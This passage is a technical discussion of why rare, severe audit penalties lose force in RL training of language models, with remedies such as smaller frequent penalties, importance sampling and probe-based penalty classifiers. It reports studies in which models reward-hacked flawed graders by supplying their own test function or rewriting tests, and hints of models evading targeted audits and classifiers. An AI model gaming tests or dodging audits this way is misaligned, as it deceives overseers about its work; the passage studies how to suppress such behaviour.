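The dot product of the parameter step with the gradient of the penalized output's log-probability estimates how much the update changed that log-probability. The step's total length is less useful and can be misleading, because the step also contains momentum from earlier batches. The dot product can even be positive, which indicates that the update made the penalized output more likely, as in the earlier example of clipping before Adam.

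Adam applies about nine-tenths of a penalty's push in later updates, so the trainer should measure the transcript's probability again about 20 updates later. The trainer can isolate the penalty's effect by saving the model and optimizer just before a penalized update, then training three copies from that point on the same stored data, with penalties of 0, F and 10F. The difference between the 0 and F copies is the effect of the penalty, and the difference between the F and 10F copies is the effect of making it ten times larger. If the F and 10F copies are nearly identical, a larger F won't help. This test takes about 60 updates of computation and no new audits.

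If the software reuses each batch for several updates, the log should also include the share of the penalized output's tokens that ratio clipping removes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that ratio clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training. The average could easily be that low even if one penalized transcript lost most of its tokens.

These logs show whether a penalty affected the model, but not whether the model now misbehaves less often. It may have learned to avoid only the wording of the penalized transcript. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, without audit labels, no one can tell whether the automatic grader is accepting wrong answers, even from a complete record of outputs, scores and gradients. Any alarm based on such a record would go off equally often whether or not the grader was making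 these errors.

The trainer therefore needs a sample of outputs that auditors check in full and that never enters training. A formula in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* by Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) gives its size. To estimate an offence rate μ with a relative error of ε, the sample must exceed

(1 − μ)/(με²)

A relative error of 10% requires 900 outputs if the penalized behavior appears in 10% of them, 9,900 if it appears in 1%, and about a million if it appears in one in 10,000.

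### Testing severity against frequency

The most direct test compares three runs that differ only in their penalties. The second run makes the penalty ten times as severe and leaves the penalty rate alone. The third makes penalties ten times as frequent and a tenth as severe. The table gives the mean gradient under plain gradient descent at the start of each run, if ordinary updates pull towards the offence with a gradient of +1:

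| Run | Penalty rate p | Severity F | Mean gradient, no clipping | Mean gradient, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 100 | −1.02 | +0.88 |
| More severe | 2% | 1,000 | −19.02 | +0.88 |
| More frequent | 20% | 10 | −1.20 | −0.20 |

If the severity of penalties affects what the model learns, the run with more severe penalties should produce far fewer offences than the baseline, and the run with more frequent penalties about as many. If training discards severity, the run with more severe penalties will match the baseline and the run with more frequent penalties will produce fewer offences. If all three runs produce the same number of offences, the penalties may still be too rare, or the auditors may be missing the offence.

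The comparison is fairer if each version is run with several random seeds. The trainer should fix the share of transcripts audited, because the penalty rate falls as the model improves. The trainer should also compare offence rates at equal task performance, since a spike can slow all learning. If audits also correct the ordinary reward, the trainer needs another run with the higher audit rate and no penalty.

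Two groups have published parts of this test for language models. Wang and colleagues held the expected fine constant in their audit experiment, as it is in the baseline and the more frequent run here. A tenfold increase in audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so group normalization can't explain why rare, severe fines did worse than frequent, small ones.

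Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, changed severity and frequency separately. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could fool by supplying its own test function. Passing the grader earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. An audit ran the real tests on some of the passing outputs and lowered the reward of any cheat it found. About 24% of outputs cheated at the start:

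| Passing outputs audited | Reward for a caught cheat | Outputs that cheated late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 | 40% and 45% (two seeds) |
| 10% | −11.5 | 2% midway, then 10%, then 45% when training continued |
| 20% | −2.5 | 0.1% and 0.3% (two seeds) |

The model lost 6 points for each cheat caught in the mild version and 15 in the severe one. If the chance of catching a cheat equals the audit rate, the expected loss per cheat was 1.5 points with severe penalties and 10% audits, and 1.2 points with mild penalties and 20% audits. The severe scheme still failed in the end, despite its higher expected penalty.

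This doesn't show what happens when hundreds of updates separate the penalties. The model produced 256 outputs per update, most of which passed the grader, so 10% audits meant more than a dozen checks in each update. Group normalization is the likelier cause of the failure. In another run with 10% audits, Li and colleagues applied the extra weight after normalization, multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, and cheating fell to 0.04%. The versions with the −11.5 penalty and the multiplied advantages each had only one seed.

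Experiments with other agents have varied one factor at a time. *ROSARL* (2023) changed the penalty for entering lava in a small grid world, and found that small penalties left the agent unsafe while large ones slowed its learning. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) compared penalties of several sizes for agents that defend a simulated computer network. Agents given penalties ten times larger and agents given scaled-down penalties reached similar final scores, −16.1 and −15.9, but those with the small penalties took longer. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) instead varied the probability of a penalty for excessive speed, from 3% to 10%, in a simulated running robot. An agent designed around the statistics of rare, extreme events still rarely failed at 3%.

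No one appears to have published an experiment that runs all three versions while also varying the optimizer or the clipping threshold. Such an experiment would show how much of the loss the optimizer and clipping each cause.

### More frequent, smaller penalties

Suppose a trainer has a total severity of 1,000 to spend over 1,000 updates of plain gradient descent with a clipping threshold of 5. The last column assumes that every update without a penalty pulls towards the offence with a gradient of +1:

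| Number of penalties | Severity of each | Total left after clipping | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 994 towards the offence |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 400 towards the offence |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 away from it |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 away from it |

Clipping leaves a penalty intact once its gradient is no longer than the threshold, so splitting it further saves nothing more at this stage.

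Even a mild penalty has to give a caught cheat a lower reward than an ordinary failure. When Li and colleagues audited every passing output but gave caught cheats the ordinary failure reward of 0.5, between 1% and 21% of outputs were still cheats late in training. With a reward of −2.5, cheating disappeared in all three seeds. If a cheat earns the same reward as a failure, it gets no negative advantage in a group where everything else has failed, so training doesn't push the model away from it. A reward of −0.25 also suppressed cheating in one seed with a third of passing outputs audited, so the penalty didn't need to be large.

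If the offence rate stays the same, 200 penalties take 200 times as many audits as one, though better targeting can reduce this number. An unnoticed cheat in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75 if no other output passes, but only 0.25 if 15 of the 16 pass. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing outputs first. Auditing up to a third of passing outputs in this order reduced cheating to at most 0.2%, while auditing groups in random order with the same limit left it between 36% and 52%. Targeted auditing also needed only about half as many audits, because the number of passing outputs fell as cheating disappeared.

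In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each audit improved the win rate by about the same amount whether auditors chose outputs at random or targeted them by how much two reward models disagreed. With targeted audits, there were 3.7% more outputs than expected just below the disagreement score that triggered an audit, compared with 0.1% more with random audits. This may be an early sign of evasion, although the difference could also be due to chance. A trainer who targets audits should keep some of them random.

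### Sampling punishable cases more often

Importance sampling makes rare cases more common in training and gives each one less weight. If a case occurs with probability P in normal use and Q in training, the software multiplies its gradient by P/Q. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts may elicit the penalized behavior, and the trainer raises their share to 1 in 10. Each of these prompts then gets a weight of 0.01. On average, one penalty of 1,000 becomes a hundred penalties of 10. In the earlier example, clipping then leaves a total of 500 instead of 5.

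In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used this method to train an agent that places backup copies of computing services in case a server fails. Their simulator made failures more frequent than in reality, in proportion to how much the failures contributed to total costs, and weights corrected for the difference. They proved that one version of the method converges to the best policy for the true failure rate.

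The trainer has to be able to produce and audit the rare cases, which is harder when nobody knows which prompts lead to the offence. If the trainer guesses wrong, a case can be rarer in training than in normal use. Its weight then exceeds 1, which may bring the spikes back. As a safeguard, Corso and colleagues describe drawing some of the samples from the normal distribution. If half come from there, no weight can exceed 2.

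The software should apply the weight to the gradient or to the normalized advantage, because group normalization would cancel much of a change in the reward. Weighted cases should also share batches with ordinary ones, because if a parameter receives gradients only from weighted cases, Adam scales those gradients back up and undoes the correction.

Inverse-propensity weighting sounds similar but has the opposite effect. It audits a random share of outputs and divides the correction by that share, so rarer audits lead to larger penalties. In an arithmetic task with 28% audits, Li and colleagues had to lower the reward for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94. With group normalization, 19% of outputs were still cheats at the end. Without it, cheating fell below 1%, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted audits. Their proof that the method preserves the average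 gradient doesn't extend to the parameter updates, because clipping and Adam are nonlinear.

### Replaying penalized transcripts

A trainer who can't afford more audits could spread one penalty over many updates by storing the penalized transcript and replaying it 200 times, each time with a gradient of 5. Under plain gradient descent, these gradients add up to the full 1,000. With only 20 replays they would add up to 100, and with Adam at β2 = 0.999 those 20 replays would move the parameter by roughly 85 learning rates instead of 4.9.

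Replaying one transcript 200 times gives the model less information than 200 different offences would. The model may learn to avoid that text and commit the same offence in other words. The stored transcript also becomes outdated as the model changes. Under PPO, ratio clipping soon stops the replays from lowering the transcript's probability further. If the software measures the ratio from a fresh starting point at each replay, the probability keeps falling, but this may damage the model by suppressing text it would hardly ever write. Weighting each replay by the ratio of the transcript's current probability to its original one makes the replays' effect fade as the transcript becomes less likely.

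Replaying also repeats any mistake by the auditor, so it makes sense to have a second auditor check a transcript before storing it.

### Predicting the audit result

The trainer can train a classifier to estimate the probability that an audit would find an offence in an output, and apply the expected penalty to every output instead of waiting for an audit. If the penalty F is 1,000 and auditors check one transcript in 1,000, an output that definitely contains an offence has an expected penalty of 1. An output with an estimated offence probability of 30% would get a penalty of 0.3 every time. These penalties are small and regular, so clipping and Adam scale them like the rest of the gradient.

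*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained such a classifier for an 8-billion-parameter coding model that could pass its tests by deleting or rewriting them. The classifier reads the internal states that the model computes while writing code, so it adds only milliseconds per output. Used as a strong penalty in GRPO, it reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

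Collecting examples takes the most effort. Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 attempts, most of them individually with the help of another language model. A run with rare audits would produce far too few labelled examples. With 512 outputs per update, 270 updates and audits of 1 transcript in 10,000, auditors would check about 14 transcripts and find one or two offences if 10% of transcripts contain one. The trainer would have to collect examples before the run, probably by seeking out offences. The examples should include failed attempts to cheat, because classifiers that learned only from successful cheating often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest code.

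Even an accurate classifier's flags are often wrong when violations are rare. If 1% of outputs are violations, and the classifier flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest, half of the flagged outputs are false positives. The model may also learn to evade the classifier. Jiang and colleagues found that detection stayed accurate throughout training in their experiments, but they cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning encouraged evasion. Some random audits are therefore still needed to check the classifier.

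### A separate optimizer for penalties

The software can also compute the penalty's gradient separately, clip it with its own threshold, and keep separate Adam averages for it that change only when a penalty arrives. The penalty and the ordinary gradients are then no longer clipped together, and the penalty doesn't increase the v used for ordinary updates.

The second Adam still cancels out a penalty's severity, so each penalty moves the parameter by about one learning rate. But the trainer can now choose that learning rate, and so knows in advance how far a penalty can move the model. If one penalty has to outweigh 200 ordinary steps, its learning rate should be more than 200 times the ordinary one. A single step that large may be unsafe, so the software should spread it over the following updates.

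The second set of averages takes about 64 gigabytes of memory for a model with 8 billion parameters at 32-bit precision. A faulty penalty would also affect the model as strongly as a correct one.

Moya and colleagues tested a related method, in which audits supply a separate correction to the gradient. They remove the part of the correction that would change how often the grader accepts answers. In theory, any reduction in accepted wrong answers then becomes an equal increase in correct ones. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a series of digits, while the grader checked only the last two. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers were accepted and 2.2% were correct. With the correction and audits of a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

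The method did much worse on Li and colleagues' arithmetic task. The original version made the model collapse within one step, and an adapted version left 65% of outputs cheating, because the ordinary reward still favoured cheating at every step. The correction without the projection left 15% cheating. A separate gradient for penalties therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh the ordinary reward, and results from one small task don't establish that it will be.

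### A higher threshold or a longer memory

The simplest change is to raise the clipping threshold c. Under plain gradient descent, raising c from 5 to 50 makes the largest penalties ten times as effective and lowers the break-even rate from one update in six to one in 51. Under Adam, the benefit depends on β2. With β2 = 0.999, the same change increases the total push from a penalty at the threshold from 4.9 to about 27 times the learning rate, and raising c further to 500 adds only about 5 more. With β2 = 0.95, raising c above 5 adds at most about 2.

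Giving Adam a longer memory, with β2 matched to the gap between penalties, helps only if the penalty's gradient is still large after clipping. The trainer would therefore also have to raise the clipping threshold and accept a slower recovery after each spike.

The order of the stages matters for every remedy. If group normalization has already removed the severity of a penalty, a higher clipping threshold or a longer memory in Adam cannot restore it. Neither change helps if a skip rule then discards the update.

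### The danger of removing the limits

Chen and colleagues trained several models on mathematics using random rewards, with and without ratio clipping. Without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. The rewards were only 0 or 1, so this happened without any severe penalty.

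A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters often improved without ratio clipping and sometimes got worse with it. But the collapse shows that a hundred good steps are not enough evidence that a run is safe without a limit. The run that collapsed lacked ratio clipping, not norm clipping, so it doesn't show how high a norm threshold can safely be. Anyone raising a norm threshold should do so gradually, save checkpoints often, and test the change with a few deliberate penalties before relying on it.

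### False penalties

The limits also protect the model from auditors' mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain the offence, and auditors find all of them but wrongly penalise 0.5% of the rest. They would issue about 600 penalties, about 500 of them false. With F = 1,000 and no limits, each false penalty would push the model away from acceptable behaviour as hard as a correct one pushes it away from the offence. If the auditors tend to misjudge the same kind of transcript, such as unusual but valid arguments, these errors will add up instead of cancelling.

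Mistakes in ordinary rewards are much less dangerous than very large false penalties. An analysis by Chen and colleagues of rewards decided by coin flips illustrates this. In a group of 16 outputs with eight right answers, correct scoring puts the right answers a total of 4 points above the group mean. With coin flips, that total averages zero and typically varies by about 1. If scoring is correct except for a false penalty of 1,000 on one right answer, the total falls by about 500 unless group normalization limits the drop.

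A trainer who wants penalties to have more effect should therefore first make them more accurate. Penalties are rare, so having a second auditor check each one adds little work. If the second auditor makes mistakes independently and at the same rate, only two or three of the 500 false accusations would remain. In practice auditors often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

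Frequent small penalties also reduce the damage from mistakes. If 5% of accusations are false, a single penalty of 1,000 has a 5% chance of being entirely wrong. Among 200 penalties of 5, about ten would be false, and the other 190, totaling 950, would still discourage the offence.
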